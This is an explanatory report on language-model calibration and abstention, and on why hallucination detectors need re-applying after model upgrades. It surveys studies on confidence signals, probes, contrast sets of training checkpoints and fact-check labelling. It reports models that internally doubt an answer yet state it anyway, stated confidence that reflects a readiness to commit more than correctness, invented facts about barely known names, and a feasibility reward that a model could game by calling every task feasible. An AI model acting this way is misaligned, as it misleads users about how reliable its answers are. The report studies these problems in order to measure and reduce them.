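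The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that did not appear in the final answer. *AbstentionBench* counts only the final answer, so a model could question at length whether a problem was solvable and still fail by giving a number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but still not abstain. For these questions, the training seems to have weakened the models' tendency to act on doubt more than their ability to notice the problem.

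Mei and colleagues varied how much two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoned before stating their confidence. More reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average, but the results depended on the task. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, while calibration error rose much more, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. With more reasoning, the models also became more confident on questions that they got wrong no matter how much they reasoned.

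The same researchers then tried using reasoning to correct the overconfidence. In a new session, a model read the reasoning behind an earlier answer and judged how likely that answer was to be right. In one example, the earlier answer dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In the new session, the model identified the date as biographical guesswork and lowered the confidence to 20%.

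This worked only when the prompt told the model to look for flaws. A neutral request to reconsider made average calibration slightly worse. Looking for flaws helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but it made Claude more overconfident. The improvement is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because all the models were below 40% accuracy on SimpleQA and generally overconfident. A prompt that lowered every confidence score would therefore have improved their calibration even if it did nothing to identify the wrong answers. Ruling that out would require checking whether AUROC also rose.

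Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. GPT-5 did better on *Confidence Bench* at its standard setting than at low effort, and Kalai and colleagues report that it hallucinates less when it reasons. OpenAI's first reasoning models declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o did.

Differences between tasks explain some of this disagreement. Reasoning can find a mistake in a calculation, and that sort of checking may help with most of the questions in *Confidence Bench*. Reasoning can't recover a date the model never learned, but it can produce arguments that make a guess look well founded. The SimpleQA result needs another explanation, because that test is almost entirely about recall. Zeng and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers of open models train them to reason. OpenAI may have trained its models in a way that preserved or encouraged abstention, but it doesn't disclose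 enough for outsiders to check. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results even for OpenAI's o1 model when they varied the reasoning effort.

### Training self-knowledge directly

Some researchers train models specifically to judge what they can do. In *KnowRL* (2025), a model proposes tasks and judges several times whether each is feasible for it. Its reward for a task $x$ is the share of its $k$ judgments $y_i$ that agree with the majority:

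$$r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i = \text{majority judgment}\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the judgment agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. If the model calls a task feasible seven times out of eight, the reward is 7/8. No one has to supply the right answers, so a developer could repeat the training cheaply for every release.

However, the reward does not depend on whether the model can do the task. A model would earn the full reward by calling every task feasible, or by proposing only tasks that are obviously easy or obviously impossible. Training for consistency can help if the majority judgment is usually right, but where the model is consistently mistaken about its abilities, the same training would reinforce the mistake. More agreement among a model's judgments therefore does not by itself mean that the model knows its abilities better. Measuring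 that requires checking whether the judgments predict success on tasks the model did not choose.

Even training with correct labels may not carry over to new tasks, as Kadavath and colleagues found with their predictor of success. Zeng and colleagues report slightly more encouraging results. Skywork's reinforcement learning was on mathematics, but its calibration error was lower than its starting model's on both GPQA (0.174, down from 0.217) and SimpleQA (0.624, down from 0.702). DeepCoder, a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning on programming, improved by less than 0.02 on both. Some of the benefit seems to transfer between subjects, but an error of 0.624 is still very large.

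A reward based on the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points would avoid the flaw in KnowRL's reward, because it would depend on whether the answer was right. It would require questions with known answers, and those questions would need to cover what users ask. Otherwise, the model might learn to be cautious only about the kinds of question it saw in training.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

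Learning more can also make it harder for a model to recognise what it doesn't know. One possible reason is the "known entity" signal that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lets a familiar name alone switch off the model's default refusal.

A minor novelist's name might be absent from an older model's training data but appear in a few lists of festival speakers in the newer model's data. When asked where she was born, the older model does not recognise her name and declines to answer. The newer model recognises her name, and that signal suppresses the refusal. The lists did not include her birthplace, so the model invents a plausible town.

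Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the signal causes this kind of error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a study of one model can't show whether an upgrade produces more such errors. A new release trained on more text would learn some facts as well as some names it knows little else about, and post-training might make it less likely to answer just because a name is familiar.

### Scale and developers' choices

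Larger models and models trained on more data know more facts, but size and training data seem to have little effect on whether a model abstains when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found almost no difference in average abstention. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but tended to abstain less often on questions about events after their training.

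The benefit of next-token prediction doesn't depend on scale either, because it encourages models of any size to assign probabilities that match how often they are right. The problem with familiar names is more likely to grow with the amount of training text. The other causes depend mainly on what developers reward and which examples they include in post-training. A developer's instructions to a finished model also matter. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing situations in which a model should not give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

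Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate hallucinations. A program that looked up answers in a correct database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it couldn't answer most questions. In practice, developers have to choose how many right answers to give up to avoid wrong ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is an example of that exchange. In the 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, it answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. When the researchers told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should always guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. The older o4-mini answered 20.2% correctly with the same instructions, so the two models knew about the same amount. By declining when unsure, GPT-5-mini gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56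 wrong ones.

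## Does a confidence score follow what the model knows, or only how hard the question is?

A confidence score can be well calibrated even if it reflects only how hard each question is, and not what a particular model has learned. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a model answers 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones correctly. A program that has this record and can tell easy questions from hard ones assigns 90% confidence to each easy question and 20% to each hard one. Its calibration error is 0 and its AUROC is 0.85, although it has never examined the model. A new model then answers 80 of the hard questions correctly, and still 90 of the easy ones. The program still assigns 20% to each hard question, so its calibration error rises to 0.30 and its AUROC falls to 0.60.

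Real confidence signals partly reflect difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to eight open models and scored each problem by the share of models that failed it. They also put each problem to a model in seven forms and counted how often its answers disagreed. When a model's answers disagreed more often, more of the other models had tended to fail the problem, with rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 on two sets of problems. Among problems the model itself had solved, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55.

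The signal may still reflect what the individual model knows. In one example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that three quarters of the models failed, but it answered only two of its seven variants correctly, so low confidence was reasonable for Qwen3-8B as well as for the group. On most questions, difficulty and a model's own knowledge lead to the same prediction, so an ordinary test can't show which one a score follows.

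### Can another model judge just as well?

If models had special access to their own knowledge, each should predict its own success better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues found no such advantage in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025; ICML 2026). They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is not very sensitive, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

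When the two models could also see the answers, Qwen was the better judge of both Llama's answers and its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects in the test.

They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. Its input was the question, the answer and the name of the model that answered. The table compares the AUROC of this general predictor with that of an alternative for each model.

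| Model whose answers are judged | Alternative | AUROC of alternative | AUROC of general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Its own P(True), without training | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained to judge itself | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | Qwen3-8B trained on Phi-3-mini's record | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B trained on Qwen3-32B's record | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The last two models were not among the eight, so the general predictor had not been trained on their answers. It had about eight times as many training examples as a predictor for a single model, which may explain why it did better. Still, a predictor trained on many examples of other models' mistakes did at least as well as a model trained to assess its own answers.

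The general predictor's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points when Xiao and colleagues showed it the option a model had chosen as well as the question, so part of its skill comes from assessing the answer itself. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

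If the same questions are hard for different models, that overlap could hide any information a model has about its own knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal state after it read the question or another model's state after it read the same question. Across all questions, the model's own state gave little or no advantage over another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a state that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

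On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own state gave better predictions for all three models and all three sets of questions. It gave no advantage on mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, while recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

However, the advantage on factual questions was small. When the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe on Gemma 2's own internal state beat the best alternative by 0.034 in AUROC on disputed TriviaQA questions. The published figures imply that Gemma 2's probe scored about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A model's internal state does seem to contain some information about which facts it knows that other models lack, but most of the information a probe uses on an ordinary test is also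 available from other models.

### Confidence, commitment and belief

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that GPT-4o's internal confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. The researchers also intervened inside Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the contrast was not simply between right and wrong answers. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations on other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

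This is good evidence that an internal signal affects the decision to answer. But the researchers chose the 50 questions by how much more confidence the model had in its best answer than in abstaining. The difference they added may therefore represent a readiness to answer as much as an estimate of being right.

Models can also make weak use of such a signal. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, models could answer a hard question themselves or pass it to a teammate. Their choice to answer had a correlation of at most 0.32 with having answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, and some of that could come from surface cues such as question length. With some of these cues controlled for, larger and more recent models generally did better, but GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

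Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, distinguished a model's readiness to answer from its correctness. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. They were told only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC, a gap that token probabilities did not show.

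The gap between how well confidence predicts a model's choices and how well it predicts correctness proves little by itself. Suppose a model reports an honest but imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, and withdraws every answer below 60%. Its confidence then predicts its choices perfectly, but predicts correctness only as well as the estimates allow. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probabilities, which predicted correctness better in the four models that answered without reasoning first. In those models, what remained still predicted whether the model would keep its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance (0.49).

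Stated confidence thus seems to depend partly on a model's tendency to commit to an answer, regardless of the evidence for it. Post-training that strengthened this tendency could raise stated confidence without adding any knowledge. In the reasoning models, however, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of the final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

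Average stated confidence also differs between models, ranging from 62% to 88% across the six tested in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*. Stated confidence predicted which model had answered far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak (0.12). A drop in confidence after an upgrade may therefore reflect a change in how the model states its confidence, even if the model is no better at recognizing its errors.

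A probe trained to recognise right answers may instead learn to recognise answers the model believes, because a model usually believes its right answers and doubts some of its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this using right answers that the model afterwards judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. Lu found the direction in a model's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones in either mathematics or questions about films, then applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the wrong answers judged right tended to score higher than the right answers judged wrong.

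Lu used only questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, and only judgements it made with high confidence, so the result does not show how often truth and belief conflict. Where the two agree, a probe that follows belief works well, but it misses errors that the model firmly believes. Still, a belief can change as the model learns, unlike a score that depends only on the question.

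### Holding the question fixed while knowledge changes

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates what a model knows from how hard the question is. The paper defines persistent calibration as a confidence score staying accurate as the model learns, without a new set of labelled answers each time. The test uses checkpoints, which are saved states of one model at different points in its training.

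For any two checkpoints, the *knowledge contrast set* contains the questions that one answers correctly and the other incorrectly. A question's difficulty can't explain why only one checkpoint answered it correctly, since both were given the same question. A confidence score that depends only on the question is the same for both checkpoints, so its AUROC on the contrast set is 0.5.

A model can lose knowledge as well as gain it during training. Between 40% and 100% of the way through pre-training, Olmo 3 7B, an open model, went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 226. Some of these 753 changes may involve facts that the model only half knew at both points.

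Selecting questions in this way distorts calibration, so confidence needs an adjustment. Suppose two checkpoints are each right 80% of the time and honestly say so. On the contrast set exactly one of the two is right about each question, so their combined accuracy is 50%, and both would look overconfident. The adjustment asks how likely it is that the first checkpoint is the right one, given that only one is. If the checkpoints' confidences are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their results are independent, the first is right and the second wrong with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$. The reverse has probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. The adjusted confidence in the first checkpoint's answer is therefore

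$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

If the two checkpoints have confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, the products are $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, which sum to 0.56. The adjusted confidence is then $0.48/0.56 = 0.86$ for the first checkpoint and $0.08/0.56 = 0.14$ for the second. If both checkpoints have a confidence of 0.8, the adjusted confidence is 0.5 for each.

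Two checkpoints of one model are not fully independent, because the later one retains much of the earlier one's knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that this dependence matters less where the checkpoints give different answers, as they do throughout the contrast set. The main results were also similar when the researchers estimated an adjustment for the dependence from the data instead of assuming independence.

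### What the contrast sets revealed

The researchers tested Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and another open model, Marin 8B. For each Olmo model, they used checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of pre-training as the earlier versions and checkpoints from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% as the later ones. They split Marin's six checkpoints into three earlier and three later. TriviaQA and Jeopardy, which cover general knowledge, each supplied about 5,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. They used BioASQ, a smaller biomedical set, only for testing.

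The researchers measured confidence by self-consistency, which they defined as the probability that a checkpoint gives to its preferred answer in any wording. They also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a model state its confidence from 0 to 9. They trained it on the earlier checkpoints and, for comparison, on the later ones, which shows what retraining for a new version could achieve. They also tested the general predictor of Xiao and colleagues. The simplest baseline always assigns higher confidence to the later checkpoint.

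The table gives AUROC on the contrast sets.

| Model and questions | Always favour later checkpoint | Self-consistency | Adapter trained on earlier checkpoints | Adapter trained on later checkpoints | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.808 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 | 0.704 |
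| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 | 0.734 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 | 0.727 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 | 0.759 |

An ordinary test over the full set of questions can miss most of the gap between two methods. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, self-consistency scored 0.886 on the full set, and the adapter trained on the later checkpoints scored 0.890. On the contrast set, self-consistency scored 0.760 and the adapter 0.825.

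Even 0.760 overstates how well self-consistency tracks what the model knows, because always favouring the later checkpoint scored 0.735. To remove that advantage, Wang and colleagues also gave equal weight to questions the model had learned to answer and questions it could no longer answer. Their figures imply that self-consistency then gave the right answer the higher confidence about 67% of the time, and the adapter trained on later checkpoints about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both methods detect some changes in what the model knows but miss many.

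The researchers also used an earlier checkpoint's self-consistency on each question, unchanged, as the confidence score for later checkpoints. AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the full sets but exactly 0.5, which is chance level, on the contrast sets. A developer who checked only the full set could conclude that the old scores still worked, although they contained no information about the new version.

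In a more demanding comparison, an earlier checkpoint judged the later checkpoints' actual answers. It may rate a right answer as more plausible than a wrong one even if it would have produced neither. Self-consistency beat this older judge in five of the six cases. The exception was again Marin on Jeopardy, where the earlier checkpoint scored 0.806 on the contrast set and self-consistency scored 0.760. The adapter trained on earlier checkpoints beat its own version of the older judge in only three cases. A score above 0.5 on a contrast set therefore doesn't prove that a method measures the current model's knowledge, since general knowledge of what sounds right can also separate the two answers.

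That kind of knowledge also explains the outside predictor's results. On Olmo 3 7B, the predictor did about as well as the adapter trained on later checkpoints, but it scored 0.08 to 0.14 lower on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, which answer more questions correctly. The predictor uses Qwen3-8B, and Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got more of the contrast-set questions wrong for these two models than for Olmo 3 7B. When Qwen3-8B can answer a question correctly, the predictor can grade both checkpoints' answers without access to their internal states. It loses this advantage when the model being graded has learned facts that Qwen3-8B lacks.

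This weakens Xiao and colleagues' case for a single outside judge, at least if that judge stays the same while models improve. It doesn't rule out a stronger judge, or one that its developer updates. Self-consistency also wasn't always better than the outside predictor. On Jeopardy questions for Olmo 3 32B, the outside predictor scored 0.759 and self-consistency 0.754.

### Carrying a score forward

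An adapter trained on an early checkpoint works surprisingly well on later ones. Wang and colleagues trained one on Olmo 3 7B 10% of the way through pre-training and used it on the finished pre-trained model, whose weights were very different. Its AUROC on the full set of TriviaQA questions was 0.870, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained on the finished model. But the adapter trained on the finished model did much worse on the 10% checkpoint, scoring 0.671 compared with the early adapter's 0.860.

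Part of the forward success must come from questions that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong. But that overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference between the two directions. The researchers suggest that internal features that appear early in training tend to persist. An early adapter can use only those features, while a late adapter may depend on others that had not yet formed at 10%.

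A confidence score that works on one checkpoint may still fail on the next. In another experiment, the researchers trained an adapter with correct labels for one checkpoint and random labels for a later one. Its performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but did not drop on the earlier one. Many ways of computing confidence fit a given checkpoint equally well, and ordinary training does not favor those that will also work on later checkpoints.

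An adapter trained on several checkpoints has fewer signals to choose from, because any signal it uses must work on all of them. For Marin on Jeopardy, training on all three earlier checkpoints instead of one raised AUROC on the contrast set from 0.562 to 0.759. Marin's TriviaQA score also rose, from 0.642 to 0.806, but mostly because the adapter became more confident in later checkpoints generally. It didn't get better at telling which facts had changed. With gains and losses weighted equally, the right answer got the higher confidence about 61% of the time whether the adapter was trained on one checkpoint or three. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, the extra checkpoints made no difference.

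The same approach also helped when the researchers trained on the later checkpoints, improving results by up to 0.03 over a separate adapter for each checkpoint. A shared adapter kept much of its advantage on the equally weighted measure even when it learned from only one checkpoint's answers, so having several states of the model seems to matter more than having the additional answers. A developer who keeps old versions of a model could use them to train a detector for the next one.

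Neither approach produced a general measure of what a model knows. When Wang and colleagues applied the adapters to biomedical questions instead of general-knowledge ones, the benefit of training on later checkpoints mostly disappeared. For Marin, an adapter trained on the later checkpoints' Jeopardy answers scored only 0.539 on the biomedical contrast sets, while self-consistency scored 0.691. Retraining an adapter for a new model version may therefore help only with the kinds of question it was retrained on.

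These experiments are also simpler than a commercial upgrade. All the models had only been pre-trained, and every question called for a short factual answer, so the results are weak evidence about long replies or about what happens when post-training changes a model's willingness to answer. The checkpoints for each model also came from a single training run, so each later version was a further-trained copy of the earlier ones. A company may instead train its next release from scratch with a different design, and then there is less reason to expect the new model to have the features an old adapter relies on.

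## Why must a detector be re-applied to each new model?

Two groups of researchers argued in 2023 that tools for detecting a model's errors go out of date when the model is updated. In *AutoHall*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2023) objected to the usual practice of having people label a model's answers as true or false. Each model needs its own labels, and those labels are "time-sensitive" because an upgrade may remove the errors they record. The second group, Zhao and colleagues, argued that further training could weaken detectors that use word probabilities or repeated sampling, because their scores depend heavily on the model's current training.

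With what later releases have added, the argument has four premises:

1. Different models fail on different questions.
2. Labelled errors of an old model describe only that model.
3. Confidence signals depend on how developers trained the model.
4. A new release can remove access that a detector needs.

Re-applying a detector can mean running it on the new model's answers, choosing a new threshold for flagging an answer, or collecting new labels and retraining the detector. The last option takes much more work than the others, and the reasons for re-applying a detector do not all justify the same amount of work.

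### New labels from old fact-checks

AutoHall makes new labels cheap by reusing claims that human fact-checkers have already marked true or false. Cao and colleagues took 2,844 such claims from three collections. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes a paragraph describing a reference for a claim. The prompt doesn't reveal whether the claim is true.
2. The model reads the claim and the paragraph together and judges whether the claim is true.
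3. If this judgment differs from the fact-checkers' verdict, the paragraph counts as a hallucination.

One false claim was that the motorcycle racer Nicky Hayden died on 19 May 2017. He died on 22 May, but ChatGPT described a Guardian article confirming the earlier date. ChatGPT's paragraph counts as a hallucination because it supports a claim that fact-checkers had marked false.

A developer can repeat all this for each release without paying anyone to label answers. For ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, between 18% and 28% of the paragraphs counted as hallucinations. On each collection, the three models' rates were within 3 percentage points of each other, but the models may have failed on different claims.

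The labels are rough. People checked 100 of ChatGPT's judgments in step 2 and found 92% correct. About 20% of the paragraphs in that setting were labeled hallucinations. If ChatGPT misjudged sound and hallucinated paragraphs at the same 8% rate, about a third of the paragraphs labeled hallucinations would be sound. The method also misses invented details that don't change the verdict. And a newer model may have been trained on the fact-checks, which would lower its hallucination rate on these claims without making it more reliable elsewhere.

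### Which questions the new model gets wrong

Comparisons of older and newer models directly support the first premise. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of older and newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but the newer models still failed some questions that the older ones had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. Each model answered only once, so the older one may have got some of these right by luck.

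An old model's low confidence in an answer does not reliably predict that an upgrade will lose it. On a multiple-choice test, low confidence partly predicted the lost answers, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 in the five pairs of old and new models with fairly similar ability. On the programming problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing. In the sixth pair, where Llama 3 replaced the much weaker Llama 2, the AUROC on the multiple-choice test was only 0.30, meaning that the lost answers tended to be ones Llama 2 had been more confident about.

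Models from different companies also fail on partly different questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between their results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. For about 83% of the questions the best model got wrong, then, at least one other model was right. With 15 models, though, some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses.

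### Shared ignorance

The main evidence against the first premise comes from a study of obscure facts by Aijaz and colleagues. Models from different families shared most of their unknown facts (an overlap of 0.75 to 0.91) but far fewer of their known ones. So an old model's list of unknown facts seems to apply to a new model, but its list of known facts does not.

But large sets overlap heavily by chance. If each model lacked a random 85% of the facts, about 72% of the facts would be unknown to both models and about 98% would be unknown to at least one. The overlap, which is the first share divided by the second, would be 0.74. If each model lacked a random 30%, it would be 0.18. In Arabic, the overlap of unknown facts was only 0.07 to 0.29 above chance. Known facts overlapped less, but still 5 to 12 times as much as chance would produce.

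The same caution applies to using one model's list to flag facts that another model doesn't know. These flags were usually right, but they beat flagging every fact by only 4 to 22 percentage points. This gain makes an old list a reasonable starting point for obscure facts, but the list is weak evidence about questions that a new model usually gets right, such as those on Colombian law.

Two models that don't know the same fact also won't necessarily both hallucinate, because one may decline to answer while the other invents an answer. Llama 3.1 expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English. If a new release guesses more often than the old one, it may give far more false answers even if the facts it doesn't know are the same.

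Making a new list may take so little time that there is little reason to rely on the old one. Aijaz and colleagues found that when a model got a fact wrong in a single attempt, the full test of eight attempts also classed that fact as unknown 91% to 97% of the time. They estimate that using a probe, followed by extra attempts where needed, would cut the time to map a 12-billion-parameter model from about 39 hours to 3 on a machine with eight graphics processors. This method requires a set of questions with known answers and, for the probe, access to the model's weights.

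### What a label describes

The second premise is true of some labels but not others. A label saying that Hayden did not die on 19 May stays correct whichever model a company releases. But a label saying that ChatGPT gave this date may not hold for the next version.

A theoretical result shows why the difference matters. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) represent the truth as a set $K$ of correct statements and a language model as the set $G$ of statements it can produce. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector isn't given $K$, but it has a list of candidates for it. It receives examples one at a time, can check whether any statement is in $G$, and must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model hallucinates.

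If all the examples are correct statements, the detector can succeed only if such examples are also enough to identify $K$ among the candidates, and for most collections of candidates they are not. Suppose a museum opens every day, either for ever or until it closes for good, and a model outputs the claim that it will never close. However many open days the detector is shown, they fit both a museum that never closes and one that closes the next day, so they can never confirm that claim. If the claim is wrong, a single statement that the museum was open on a certain day, marked as false, would be enough to show it.

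Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible when the detector has statements labelled false as well as statements labelled true. The detector checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false, and if it does, concludes that the model hallucinates.

This proof does not require the false statements to be errors that a particular model made. The same labelled statements would therefore work for every release, and the detector would only have to query each new model. The result supports testing each new release, but not relabelling the statements each time.

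It is also far from a practical detector. The proof guarantees the right verdict eventually, but sets no limit on how many examples that takes. The verdict is also only about whether a model ever produces a falsehood, which every current model does, and doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

A trained detector depends more on the old model because it learns what that model's typical errors look like. Those errors are still valid examples of false statements, but the new model's errors may look different. Kadavath and colleagues found, for instance, that larger models' answers were harder to grade.

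People who try to detect AI-written text have a similar problem. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares detectors that nobody updates with detectors trained on all past versions and detectors retrained at each release. According to the paper, text from a new version commonly arrives before anyone has training data for it. Users of trained hallucination detectors face the same lack of data at each release, and releases are frequent. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new general-purpose models on six dates between 9 July and 17 November 2026. The adapters that Wang and colleagues trained on early checkpoints suggest that old labels can sometimes substitute for new ones, at least within one training run.

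### Signals that change with training

Post-training can make a previously useful signal, such as a model's confidence, almost useless to a detector. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option of a multiple-choice question. Their confidence was therefore almost the same for every question, so a detector that looked for low confidence would have had little basis for flagging one answer over another. Mistral's models were an exception, so developers can't assume that post-training will have this effect and correct for it.

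A signal that helps with one model can do harm with another. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* reports that confidence after reasoning was very useful in the model trained with reinforcement learning, but using it to select answers from a version trained by on-policy distillation made results worse. In on-policy distillation, a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own output.

Theory also gives little assurance that a signal will still work after post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts good calibration only after training that rewards a model for predicting text accurately. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. After post-training, the confidence a model states in words can be better calibrated than its probabilities, according to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident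 in Their Own Responses* (2026). The best signal may therefore change from one version to the next.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A detector that asks a model to grade its own answers may therefore need different thresholds before and after this training.

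Not every upgrade breaks every signal. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting which of the old model's right answers the new model would get wrong. On the multiple-choice test, the new model's own confidence predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 in all five of the closer pairs. On programming problems, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the new answer often added information, but how much depended on the pair. No signal was best for every task and every upgrade. The third premise is therefore a good reason to test a signal on each release, but not to assume it has stopped working.

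### Access that disappears

An upgrade can stop a detector from running at all. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, developers had to switch off that model's reasoning to get token probabilities or to set the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, offers neither option, and developers can't switch its reasoning off. This rules out detectors that average token probabilities, while those that compare repeated answers still work, though their users can no longer raise the temperature to make the answers more varied.

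The model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed that model in June, August, October and November 2026. A company that tested its detector on "chat-latest" in September would have been using it on a different model by the end of October.

Providers also retire old models. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. After that, nobody will be able to collect new answers from it to check whether a detector's results changed because of the model or the questions.

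This premise mostly applies to closed models, since anyone can keep a copy of an open one. It matters much less for detectors that need only the text of an answer. Where it applies, retraining won't help, and the user has to find another method.

### The same detector with fewer errors to find

As errors become rarer, a detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) falls, even if the detector works exactly as well as before. If a share $e$ of all answers is wrong, a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones has a precision of

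$$\frac{0.8e}{0.8e + 0.1(1-e)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from an older model that is wrong 30% of the time and a newer one that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 30% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 9% | 1% |

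A flag usually meant an error with the older model but is usually a false alarm with the newer one, so a user who hasn't noticed the change will reject many right answers. The detector would have to flag only about 1.2% of right answers to bring the share of correct flags back to 77% while still catching 80% of errors. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would normally miss more errors too.

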